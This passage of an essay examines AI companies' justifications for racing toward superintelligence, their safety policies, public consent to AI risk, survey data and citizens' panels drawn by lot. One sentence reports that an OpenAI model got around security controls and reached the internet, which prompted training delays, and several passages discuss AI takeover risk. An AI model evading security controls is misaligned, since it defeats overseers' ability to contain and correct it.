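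This is a good answer, but it justifies less than companies tend to want. It works only if joining the race lowers the risk, and a company that says its model "adds little" admits that the model adds some risk. If the risk with both companies racing were 18% instead of 10%, the first company should stay out. This could easily be the case, since new competitors make everyone hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices has been worth it.

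The companies are also poor judges of whether they make things safer. According to Häggström, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founding may have looked like an improvement given who was already in the race, but there are now four companies racing instead of one.

### Rivals in the companies' own rules

Anthropic has changed the baseline it compares a release with. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment made no exception for what rivals might do, so the implied alternative to an unsafe release was to wait.

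In its rewritten policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now lists what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low, but says it can't commit to doing all of it alone.

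The policy also provides for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The baseline is a world in which rivals build anyway. "Unavoidably" is doubtful, because rivals and governments could avoid those risks even if Anthropic cannot. The policy limits the argument's use. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. When the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must also analyse its competitors and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must then approve the risk report.

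An appendix covers cases in which waiting would work. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain the risk, it will also delay as needed to match their safety measures. This is roughly the strategy suggested by the two-company table, to wait if the others will. But both commitments lapse if even one rival at the frontier is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

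OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The baseline is a world in which the rival's system is already out, so OpenAI can't invoke the clause on a mere guess about what rivals will do. The clause could still work like a ratchet, since each company can relax a little in response to the last one, and no single step adds much risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

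The companies' actions that autumn suggest their rivals' behaviour is less fixed than these clauses imply. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security controls and reached the internet, and Anthropic followed with its own delay in November. Lotz reports that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Delays of months by two American companies don't show that everyone would accept a long pause. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

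But he also wants laws to slow frontier AI development, and on the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for all developers. If governments adopted and enforced rules like these, a company could no longer say that its rivals would go ahead regardless, and it would have to compare its next release with waiting.

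## The dispute over consent to AI risk

If all developers had to follow the same rules, they could no longer use their rivals as an excuse, but governments could write those rules without asking most of the people at risk. Some critics of the AI companies think those people must agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Others think agreement is unnecessary if the benefits are large enough.

### Häggström's majority and Bostrom's patient

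Häggström argued in 2025 that AI companies need people's collective consent, though he doesn't ask for each person to have a veto. People would give this consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks the companies would need it even if their plans succeed, because advanced AI would then disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society.

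In 2026 he asked for a solid majority of the world's population, which is a much larger demand because elections are national. Americans could vote for superintelligence by a landslide, but they make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence contains "not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a shockingly elitist mindset. A forum reader similarly objected that Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to help her choose. In his view, the analysis leaves open who ought to decide about AI. He added that the real outcome will probably come from processes that fall short of full legitimacy, so the most important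 question may be how various people might want to nudge it.

The first part of this reply seems right, but if the patient decides, the paper can't show that an early launch would be permissible. The second part is weaker, because predicting that the process will probably be illegitimate doesn't excuse the people who make it illegitimate.

Even on Bostrom's own terms, the delay from asking would also do less harm than one might expect. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose the world spent a year debating superintelligence and then voted. Even if an immediate launch would have saved all of those people, the delay would save more expected lives than it lost if the year's debate and research lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

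### Russian roulette with a prize

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with every human being without permission. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argue that building superintelligence is riskier than playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery answers the objection that the gamble is a bad one, but Russell also objects that someone else is holding the gun. Adding a prize separates these two objections. A stranger fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a sleeping man who has 40 years left to live. If the man survives, he gets a treatment that adds 20 years. The gamble raises his remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50 (5/6 × 60), but the stranger still does something monstrous, because he could have woken the man and asked. The benefit doesn't justify what he did, just as it doesn't justify the doctor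 who operates on a conscious patient without telling him.

The roulette case shows that good prospects aren't enough when asking is easy, but it doesn't show what to do when people disagree. The stranger has only one man to wake, and if that man says no, nobody else loses anything. When eight billion people share a gamble, one person who refused would decide for all the others.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published a statement that Russell and many other researchers signed. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A system could meet either condition without the other. For example, scientists might agree that it is safe although most people don't want it. The statement leaves open how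 much support counts as strong, and whether "public" means Americans or everyone.

Häggström describes an older case in which a few people took such a risk for everybody. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged ignition very unlikely but wrote that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead anyway. The people in charge could at least say that wartime secrecy prevented them from asking anyone, but AI companies can't say this because they announce their plans in public.

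### The charges of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic races to be first because it thinks it is the only responsible laboratory.

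Developers can reply that they are gambling with their own lives too. This is some evidence that they sincerely think the gamble is worth taking, but it doesn't give them anyone's permission. Häggström's taxi driver would also die if the car fell short. An executive who will become extremely rich if all goes well also has more to gain than a passenger does, so his willingness to take the risk is weak evidence of whether she should.

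Days before Coxon's posts, Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accused companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. The charge of tyranny is a complaint about who decides. Since a tyrant can make good decisions, just showing that the gamble has good odds doesn't answer Torres.

Other critics distrust all talk of existential risk from AI. After several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown that month, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, such as those from data centres and AI weapons. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics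 Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

These critics could be right about the industry's motives and wrong about the risk, since a warning can serve the industry's interests and still be true. But their argument raises a problem for anyone who judges AI by people's prospects. A family in a war zone may already be much more likely to die from an AI-guided weapon than in an AI takeover, and an ex ante contractualist should give that complaint more weight. A worldwide vote on extinction risk alone would exclude the family's complaint. Häggström's version of consent also covers what AI does to society if it works, so it could include that complaint.

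### Benefits for whom?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, rejects the demand for consent. In an online debate, he said he would rather weigh costs and benefits in a utilitarian way than rely on "rigid or abstract notions of societal consent". He thinks that for people alive now, the benefits of faster technological and economic progress significantly outweigh the risk that AI will violently disempower them, and that this justifies actively pursuing AI.

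Barnett's utilitarian argument relies on a total, which rises and falls with the average if the population is fixed, so it is close to Bostrom's calculation for the average person. Neither shows that each person gains. Suppose AI development adds 10 years to the life expectancy of seven people and takes 8 years from each of three others. The total rises by 46 years and the average by 4.6, but the project fails the ex ante Pareto principle because three people lose. An ex ante contractualist would compare the 8 years each of the three would lose with the 10 years each of the seven would miss if the project were rejected. She could still favour the project. If the seven gained only 5 years each, she would have to reject it, although the total would still rise by 11 years.

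Developers usually promise something that sounds stronger. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity". This could be a promise to humanity as a whole, which OpenAI could keep even if some people lost out, or a promise to every person.

Even on the more generous reading, the promise doesn't meet the ex ante test, because it only describes what happens if things go well. Suppose AI would give everyone one extra year of life but carries a 5% risk of killing them all. A woman with 40 years left can then expect 0.95 × 41, or about 39 years. The project leaves her worse off in expectation, even if the company is right that a successful system will benefit everyone. To pass the test, a developer must account for the risk of catastrophe and still show that the project is good for her in particular.

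Russell, Coxon and Torres's objection doesn't depend on any of these calculations, because it concerns each person's permission, which no total, average or individual benefit can supply. Häggström takes an intermediate position, wanting everyone to have a say but accepting that some people would be outvoted.

### What people say they would accept

Few surveys ask people what level of AI risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on one that does, a survey of 933 Australians in which half wouldn't accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Noetel puts skilled forecasters' estimates of catastrophic AI risk by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, so even the lowest estimate is twice the risk that half the respondents refused.

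He also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a person has a 95% chance of surviving an immediate launch. With a ten-year delay, she has to live through the ten years and then has a 99.5% chance of surviving the launch. Waiting is therefore better for her if her chance of living through the ten years is above about 95.5%, which is true for most Australians until some time in their fifties. Younger respondents who backed the delay chose the better option for their own survival. But more than a third of Australian adults are over 55, so if the sample resembled the country, some of the 80% who backed the delay were willing to lower their own chances.

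The support for a 50-year delay is more striking, because even an eighteen-year-old Australian has only about a 90% chance of living another 50 years. So even if the delay removed the risk completely, every adult would be more likely to live to see a successful launch if it happened now. Those who prefer to wait either don't expect AI to do much for them or care about something besides their own lifespan.

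Most surveys of Americans do not specify how large the risk is. *AI Principles* (2026), a Future of Life Institute poll of likely voters, tested a principle close to the institute's 2025 statement. Public First polled Americans for Politico in September 2026, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). *my hobby running deranged surveys* gives the results of unusual questions that its writer pays polling firms to ask. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) is about AI in general.

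| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | Should there be a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| Sputnik, on the Politico poll | Americans online, September 2026 | Should developers pause more advanced AI or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
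| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | 200 to 500 Americans per question | Is building superintelligent AI a good idea? | 6% good, 75% bad |
| Verasight | 1,000 Americans, May 2026 | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | 35% agree, 37% disagree |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. People are divided about "AI", which many of them already use, and strongly against "superintelligence". The first question in the table also makes refusal easy, because few people would object to waiting until scientists agree that something is safe. When the Politico poll included a drawback of caution, opinion was closer, with 43% willing to accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safer systems and 37% willing to take the risk to keep its lead.

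CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter the benefits.

People don't necessarily want to decide for themselves. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develops, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. Someone who would leave the decision to scientists hasn't agreed to the risk, but she may not insist on a vote.

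All of these surveys come from two rich countries. They suggest that most Americans would currently refuse superintelligence, but they can't show what most people in the world would say.

### Three people who refuse

Suppose Dana, Erik and Farah each have 40 years left to live, and each turns down an offer of another 20 years in exchange for a 1% risk of everyone dying. The offer would greatly increase each person's expected years of life. Even a very cautious person, who would take at most a 5% risk of death to double her remaining life, should accept a risk of nearly 3% for those extra 20 years.

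Dana refuses because she has small children and wants humanity to carry on after her. The offer risks things that matter more to her than 20 years of old age. A defender of the gamble can't call her refusal a mistake, and a calculation that leaves out these wishes is wrong about her.

Erik refuses because he doesn't believe he would get the 20 years, so he is turning down a different offer, in which he takes the risk and gets nothing. Readers of *my hobby running deranged surveys* suggested that many people answer this way. When the survey described a world without scarcity, only 51% were in favour, and one reader compared this to phoning people to ask whether they would like to save half on their car insurance. Nearly everyone would like that, but most would suspect a trick and hang up.

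If the 20 years are real, Erik is mistaken about his interests, and his refusal doesn't show that the gamble is bad for him. Barnett similarly doubts that people's views on large policy questions reveal what they want for their own lives. But Noetel found that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety, so Erik's suspicion isn't foolish. A defender who disregards Erik's refusal as a mistake should also disregard the consent of anyone who was misled about the risk.

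Farah believes in AI's benefits and thinks the gamble is good for her, but she refuses it because she doesn't think a company has any right to gamble with her life. Her refusal stands whether or not the calculation is correct, much as a conscious patient may refuse an operation that would help. A veto would let her decide for everyone else, but she can still reasonably demand a share in the decision and, if she is overruled, a reason based on her own prospects.

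Pollsters can't tell these people apart if they record only the refusals. To distinguish them, pollsters could ask those who refuse whether they would accept if they were sure of the benefits, and whether they would accept if most of the world had voted for it. Erik might say yes to the first question and Farah to the second, while Dana would probably say no to both.

A sceptic might doubt that poll answers mean much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may not have meant it. Others may see no candidate who would act on the risk, or may worry more about next month's rent. Ordinary behaviour is no better a guide. Avoiding chatbots doesn't protect anyone from an AI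 takeover, so people who use them haven't thereby agreed to the risk.

### The people who lose the vote

If 60% of the world's 8 billion people voted for superintelligence and 40% against, 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had refused. The required level of support depends on how we count the two billion children under fifteen. If Häggström's solid majority means 60% of everyone alive, 4.8 billion people have to agree, which is 80% of those aged fifteen or over. If it means 60% of voters, the children have no influence.

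People on the losing side of a vote can try to persuade the others, and nobody treats their opinion as unimportant. That answers most of the complaint about exclusion that Scanlon's value of choice supports, and it might be enough for Farah, but she still hasn't consented. In politics, people usually accept losing partly because they can win next time and repeal the law. After a launch that ends in extinction or an AI takeover, there would be no next time, but if the world votes to wait, it can reverse that decision a year later. This is a good reason to demand a larger majority for launching than for waiting. Waiting is irreversible for a dying man, however, although his illness would kill him, not the voters.

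Majorities can also choose badly even when every voter understands the odds. In the earlier example of launching now or waiting ten years, if success adds 20 years to each life, a young person loses about 12 expected years from an immediate launch and an old person loses about 7 from waiting. If six old people and four young people vote in their own interests, the launch wins by six to four, although the young have the strongest complaints and lose more in total (48 years against 42). If six young people and four old people voted instead, and success added centuries of life, the majority would choose to wait, although the old would have the strongest complaints.

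Majority consent still exposes the people who lose the vote to a risk they didn't accept, so the winners owe them a justification. The ex ante test can provide part of it. If four young people are outvoted on a launch that is bad for them, they have a serious complaint about being outvoted. If the launch were good for each of them too, any who still objected could complain only that they couldn't stop it, and the only way to prevent that complaint is to give everyone a veto.

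## Whether a panel drawn by lot can stand in for the test

Someone has to work out whether a risk is good for each person who bears it, and eight billion people can't meet to do that. A panel of a hundred could, and its members could spend months on a question that most voters would consider for an evening.

### A hundred English speakers

On 22 June 2025, in the comments on Barnett's forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked Barnett to imagine a panel of a hundred people picked at random from everyone who can speak and read English. They would spend several months reading books and questioning experts, then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment (AI taking power from people by force) is worth accepting for faster AI progress, and whether speeding up AI worldwide is good at all. Greenblatt asked what Barnett thought they would conclude,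 and whether he would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him.

Barnett replied eight days later that the panel would answer the wrong question, because people don't reason about large policies as they do about their own lives. This is a fair criticism of Greenblatt's question, but the organisers could instead ask each member what risk of death she would accept for 20 more healthy years, and what else she would want to protect. These questions would fit the ex ante test, which also concerns each person's own life.

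Barnett also thinks a few months isn't long enough for most people to understand such complex issues. He compares the panel to people who read about vaccines online for a few months and then take over vaccine policy from people with PhDs. The comparison works for estimating how often a vaccine causes paralysis, but less well for deciding how much paralysis is worth accepting to prevent a given number of deaths, because immunologists don't learn from their training how bad it is to lose the use of a leg.

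Barnett guessed that the panel would let AI development continue at roughly its current rate, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation of familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. He thought a sizeable minority would insist on staying ahead of China. He expected this because he thought the members would largely defer to the policymakers and academics who had studied the subject, most of whom took that position. If he is right, the members' lack of expertise matters less, but the panel adds little, because its verdict will change whenever expert opinion does. Several heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown since he wrote, so a deferential panel might well decide differently today. Barnett doubted that even a verdict in favour of pausing AI would change his mind, though he said it would depend on how the exercise was run.

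Greenblatt chose English speakers for simplicity, but fewer than one person in five speaks English. Those who don't are more likely to be poor, and so less likely to get an expensive treatment that extends life. A panel without them would probably make the gamble look better than it is.

### Judging, predicting and consenting

The value of a panel's verdict depends on what its members are supposed to do. They might judge whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, predict what a better-informed public would think, or consent on everyone's behalf.

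| Task | What it requires | What a lottery contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy | Knowing every kind of position people are in, and comparing their complaints well | Members who mostly have no stake in the industry, but no guarantee that every position is represented |
| Predicting informed public opinion | A representative sample and balanced information | The sample, if the people it selects agree to serve |
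| Consenting for others | Permission from each person to decide for them | Nothing |

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what an informed public would think. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's views, describes the method. Organisers poll a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, and people can become less polarised about complex policies.

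Even a perfectly random panel of 100 gives only a rough prediction. If 55 members end up in favour of launching superintelligence, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so support among an informed public could be between 45% and 65%. The members have also spent months persuading one another, and a different hundred might have reached a different conclusion. Running several panels separately would show how much the result depends on who was drawn.

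An accurate prediction would still be only hypothetical consent. It may show that a launch fits people's own deeper aims, which was one of Enoch's two concerns, but it doesn't give anyone the last word. Farah wants a share in the decision, and learning that she would have agreed doesn't give her one.

A lottery can't produce actual consent either. A patient who names her sister to make medical decisions for her gives the sister that authority, but nobody names the members of a panel drawn by lot. The draw is fair if everyone had the same chance of selection, but on Thomson's account Ann has to give up her claim herself. If the world first voted on whether to accept a panel's decision as binding, some people would vote no, and the panel's authority over them would come from the majority.

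If members only judge reasons, their reliability matters a great deal, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. If each of 101 members independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority will be wrong just as often. Members who have all heard the same misleading forecast aren't independent, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that they're right.

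### Whether outsiders should trust a panel

Most people will never serve on a panel, so they need a reason to trust those who do. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that panels can act as trusted proxies for everyone else, and Warren and Gastil (2015) developed the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*. Nobody has time to study every public decision, so we all have to trust others on most of them. That trust is well placed when those people are competent and have our interests in mind. Certificates help us choose a doctor, and elections give politicians a reason to consider our interests. But when a political question is contested, we have little basis for deciding whose summary of it to believe. Warren and Gastil think panels could offer one we can trust, because their members have studied the question and deliberated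 about it.

One of their examples is British Columbia, where a panel of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system. In a 2005 referendum, the proposal narrowly missed the 60% it needed to pass. The other is Oregon, where small panels study ballot measures and report to other voters. In both places, the panels informed a public vote but did not replace it.

This kind of trust suits the parts of the AI question where everyone's interests coincide, such as whether a company's safety tests were any good. Whether to launch now or wait is different, because the interests of a man of eighty and a girl of ten conflict. Her parents can't assume that a panel of adults will consider her interests. People may not trust panels anyway. In survey experiments on panels in three American states, respondents were on average unsure about them or inclined to distrust them, and explaining how the panels worked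 didn't increase their trust.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting panels make decisions would leave a political system less democratic. She disputes the idea that outsiders should accept a panel's decision because its members are people like them. A representative panel resembles the public, including its disagreements. If 60 members vote for a launch and 40 vote against it after hearing the same evidence, an outsider can't tell which side she would have joined. Lafont compares this to advice on poverty, where someone who trusts Oxfam can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. An outsider could read the panel's reasons and see whether she agrees, but then she would be trusting her own judgement and not the panel's.

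Deliberation makes the problem worse. A panel is useful because its members learn and change their minds, but their views then no longer resemble those of the public they came from. Lafont thinks people who must follow such a panel without knowing its reasons are deferring blindly, much as they would to experts. Such deference would be hard to defend if most people opposed superintelligence and a panel approved it after months of study. Officials who followed the panel would be exposing the public to a risk it had refused, for reasons most people had never heard.

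Lafont still sees a use for panels. If a representative group comes round to a minority's view after hearing both sides, the minority can cite that to give everyone else a reason to reconsider. In a later reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she still prefers using panels to involve the wider public over giving them the power to decide. A panel that published a strong objection to a launch would be doing what she recommends, since people could examine the objection for themselves.

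### Dividing the work with experts

The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives panels a narrower task. In his proposal, as *Sentience and society* summarises it, experts assess the evidence and the public deliberates about which precautions are proportionate. The proposal concerns animals, and perhaps AI systems, that might be able to suffer, but it could also apply to the risks AI poses to people.

Birch worries that without a panel, experts build their own values into their advice. When British epidemiologists recommended closing schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that protecting hospitals and vulnerable patients outweighed the harm to children, though no public process had compared the two. An AI expert who calls a 2% risk of extinction "acceptable" makes the same kind of judgement.

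He used to suspect that a panel would simply repeat the experts' opinions and pass them off as the will of the people. He changed his mind after answering questions from panels on genome editing in farm animals. The members deferred to experts about the science but disagreed with them on many questions of value. They noticed, for instance, that the technology might serve companies better than consumers or animals. This is only one observer's impression of one set of panels, but it counts somewhat against Barnett's prediction that members would defer.

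Under Birch's plan, at least 150 people hear the evidence together, discuss it in groups of 10 to 25 and then vote. They can add members from any minority that a policy would affect unusually badly, and elected politicians decide what to do with the recommendation. He wouldn't ask anyone to defer to a panel on a change as radical as a law requiring everyone to be vegan. If a panel recommended a moratorium on AI but the government had won an election by promising to invest in AI, he would hold a referendum. Launching superintelligence would be far more radical than compulsory veganism, so by Birch's standards a panel could only advise on it.

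*Sentience and society* raises the concern that experts also make value judgments in their part of the work. For example, a forecaster has to decide how much evidence of danger is worth mentioning, and whether a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe if everyone survives. If the experts give a panel only a number, the panel relies on these choices without seeing them, so it needs to be able to question how the experts framed the risk.

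*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue 2026) divides the work similarly. Panels would say how much risk a society is prepared to bear, and specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which need fast answers and may involve dangerous information. A panel could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept to those limits.

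### Outvoting the strongest complaint

Birch's panel ends with a vote, as most panels do, so a majority can outvote the people with the strongest complaint, just as in an electorate. Suppose a release would shorten the life of one woman on a panel of 100 people by 15 years and give the other 99 two more years each. If they all vote in their own interest, the panel approves the release by 99 to 1, although her complaint is the strongest. If the lottery leaves her out, the panel approves it unanimously, and she would still lose 15 years.

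Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. DemocracyNext, which promotes panels of this kind, says their members look for supermajority common ground. That may be a good way to make ordinary policy, but agreement among 95 of 100 members doesn't show how much the other five stand to lose.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a procedure that comes closer to Scanlon's test. Its formal model, designed for robots and digital assistants in people's homes, generates every objection that the people affected could raise on their own behalf and every reason they could give in favour, then compares these one against another. An objection gains no weight from the number of people who share it. The model works best when the facts are settled and only moral reasons are in dispute. That is often true of decisions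 in the home, but much of the disagreement about AI is about the facts.

### Finding everyone with a complaint

A panel drawn by lot can also easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, each seat has a 99% chance of going to someone outside it. The chance that a panel of 100 includes nobody from the group is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

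| Size of panel | Chance of missing a group that is 1% of the population | Chance of missing a group that is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 150 | 22% | 86% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Many such groups could have a distinctive complaint about AI. If there are twenty of them, each with 1% of the population, a panel of 100 will on average have nobody from seven. If only one member has a rare illness and the panel splits into ten discussion groups, nine of them will talk without that member. Organisers can reserve seats, but they have to know in advance which characteristics matter, and someone's health or chances of getting treatment may matter more here than age, sex or region. A lottery among adults also excludes children.

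A contractualist can reasonably reply that a panel needs every standpoint but not every person, because Scanlon's test uses generic reasons. If no dying man is on the panel, an oncologist or a widow can explain what he would lose by waiting, and a parent can speak for the girl. But second-hand reports may be weaker than they should be. Birch quotes W. E. B. Du Bois's remark that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings", and it is better to hear from someone in the position when possible. Random selection is still useful because it brings in people with complaints the organisers would not have thought of.

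A procedure built around complaints could go as follows.

1. Organisers describe the policy and the alternatives that governments could bring about. Members may add alternatives of their own.
2. Organisers invite objections from anyone and go looking for the people with the most to lose and the least to gain. They merge objections that rest on the same reason, so that ten thousand identical letters count once.
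3. At least two independent teams of forecasters estimate how people in each position would fare under each alternative, and members question them about where they disagree.
4. Members compare the strongest objection to the policy with the strongest objection to each alternative.
5. Supporters of the losing option may revise it to meet the objection, and members compare again.
6. Members publish their reasons, and anyone who can show that they missed a stronger objection may reopen the question.

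In a comparison with invented figures, a young woman who couldn't afford the new treatments would lose 12 expected years of life if companies launched superintelligence now instead of waiting, and a dying man would lose 8 if they waited.

| | Strongest objection to launching now | Strongest objection to waiting | Option with the weaker objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 12 years, from the young woman | 8 years, from the dying man | Wait |
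| Companies guarantee her the treatments | 5 years | 8 years | Launch |
| Governments also speed up ordinary medical research for him | 5 years | 3 years | Wait |

If the members had stopped after the companies' offer, they would have approved the launch. Whoever decides when to stop looking for alternatives can therefore decide the result. The members should have this power, not the organisers.

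Panel members may disagree about which of two objections is stronger and have to vote. They would then be voting as a jury does, on what they think is true, rather than on what each of them wants. They may also overlook somebody, a mistake that is easier to correct during a delay than after a launch.

### Panels that have met

Several panels have discussed AI, mostly its everyday uses. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people chosen by lot wrote 20 proposals about privacy, transparency and human control. The main worries were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The organisers started with 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex, and included people aged 16 and over (EPFL AI Center, 2025). A random list of addresses doesn't guarantee a random panel,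 because many people won't give up the time.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a larger exercise, a deliberative poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which makes it possible to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about things like jobs, health care and housing. The law doesn't deal with generative AI, so the poll wasn't about the systems that might cause a catastrophe. In 2026 the lab ran a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Microsoft and DoorDash were among the companies that took part.

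Deliberation can make people more favourable to AI. Fishkin and his colleagues found, in an experiment with a control group, that participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses, according to a summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Arnesen, Tai and Serban also report in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI. They study whether the effect differs between groups, using a poll that the Stanford lab ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

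Discussion can make people more worried about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterward agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. This audience chose to attend a talk about AI risk and was already very worried when it arrived, so it can't stand in for the public.

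These studies asked different people different questions, but they suggest that the choice of material matters a lot. An organizer could try to steer a panel toward approving a launch by spending the first week on cancer treatments, or toward refusing it by starting with AI takeover. A company that hopes to launch a system shouldn't choose the materials alone. One safeguard would be to let committed supporters and opponents each prepare half of the briefing, much as opposing lawyers each present their side in a trial.

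Another group, the AI Risk Inquiry, did spend five weeks studying the risks of AI in general. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the policies the group agreed on by consensus, starting with limits on the energy and water that data centres use. Consensus is closer to the contractualist test than a majority vote is, because one member with a strong objection can block a proposal. But a member with a weak objection can block one too, a tired member may give up a good objection, and people outside the group have no veto.

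The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent panel on AI for the United Kingdom. The recommendation came from a meeting of stakeholders in March 2026, not from people chosen by lot. A permanent panel could withdraw its approval when tests went badly, which would be a clear advantage in judging AI risk.

Nobody appears to have asked a panel drawn by lot whether a risk of catastrophe from frontier AI can be justified to each person, or to have had one search for the strongest minority objection and see whether anybody could answer it. Greenblatt's hundred people are still a thought experiment. A trial wouldn't be hard to design. Two panels could follow the same procedure separately, and if they came back with different strongest objections, nobody should rely on either panel to have found all the strong objections.

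### Simulating the agreement

It would be quicker to let a computer work out what people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests something like this for the decisions AI systems make in daily use. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate, but that takes far too long, so an AI system should use substitutes that take less time and effort. It might follow a rule people have already settled on, or simulate the bargain those affected would strike. The paper treats citizens' assemblies as a form of actual bargaining, which takes more of both but is closer to the ideal.

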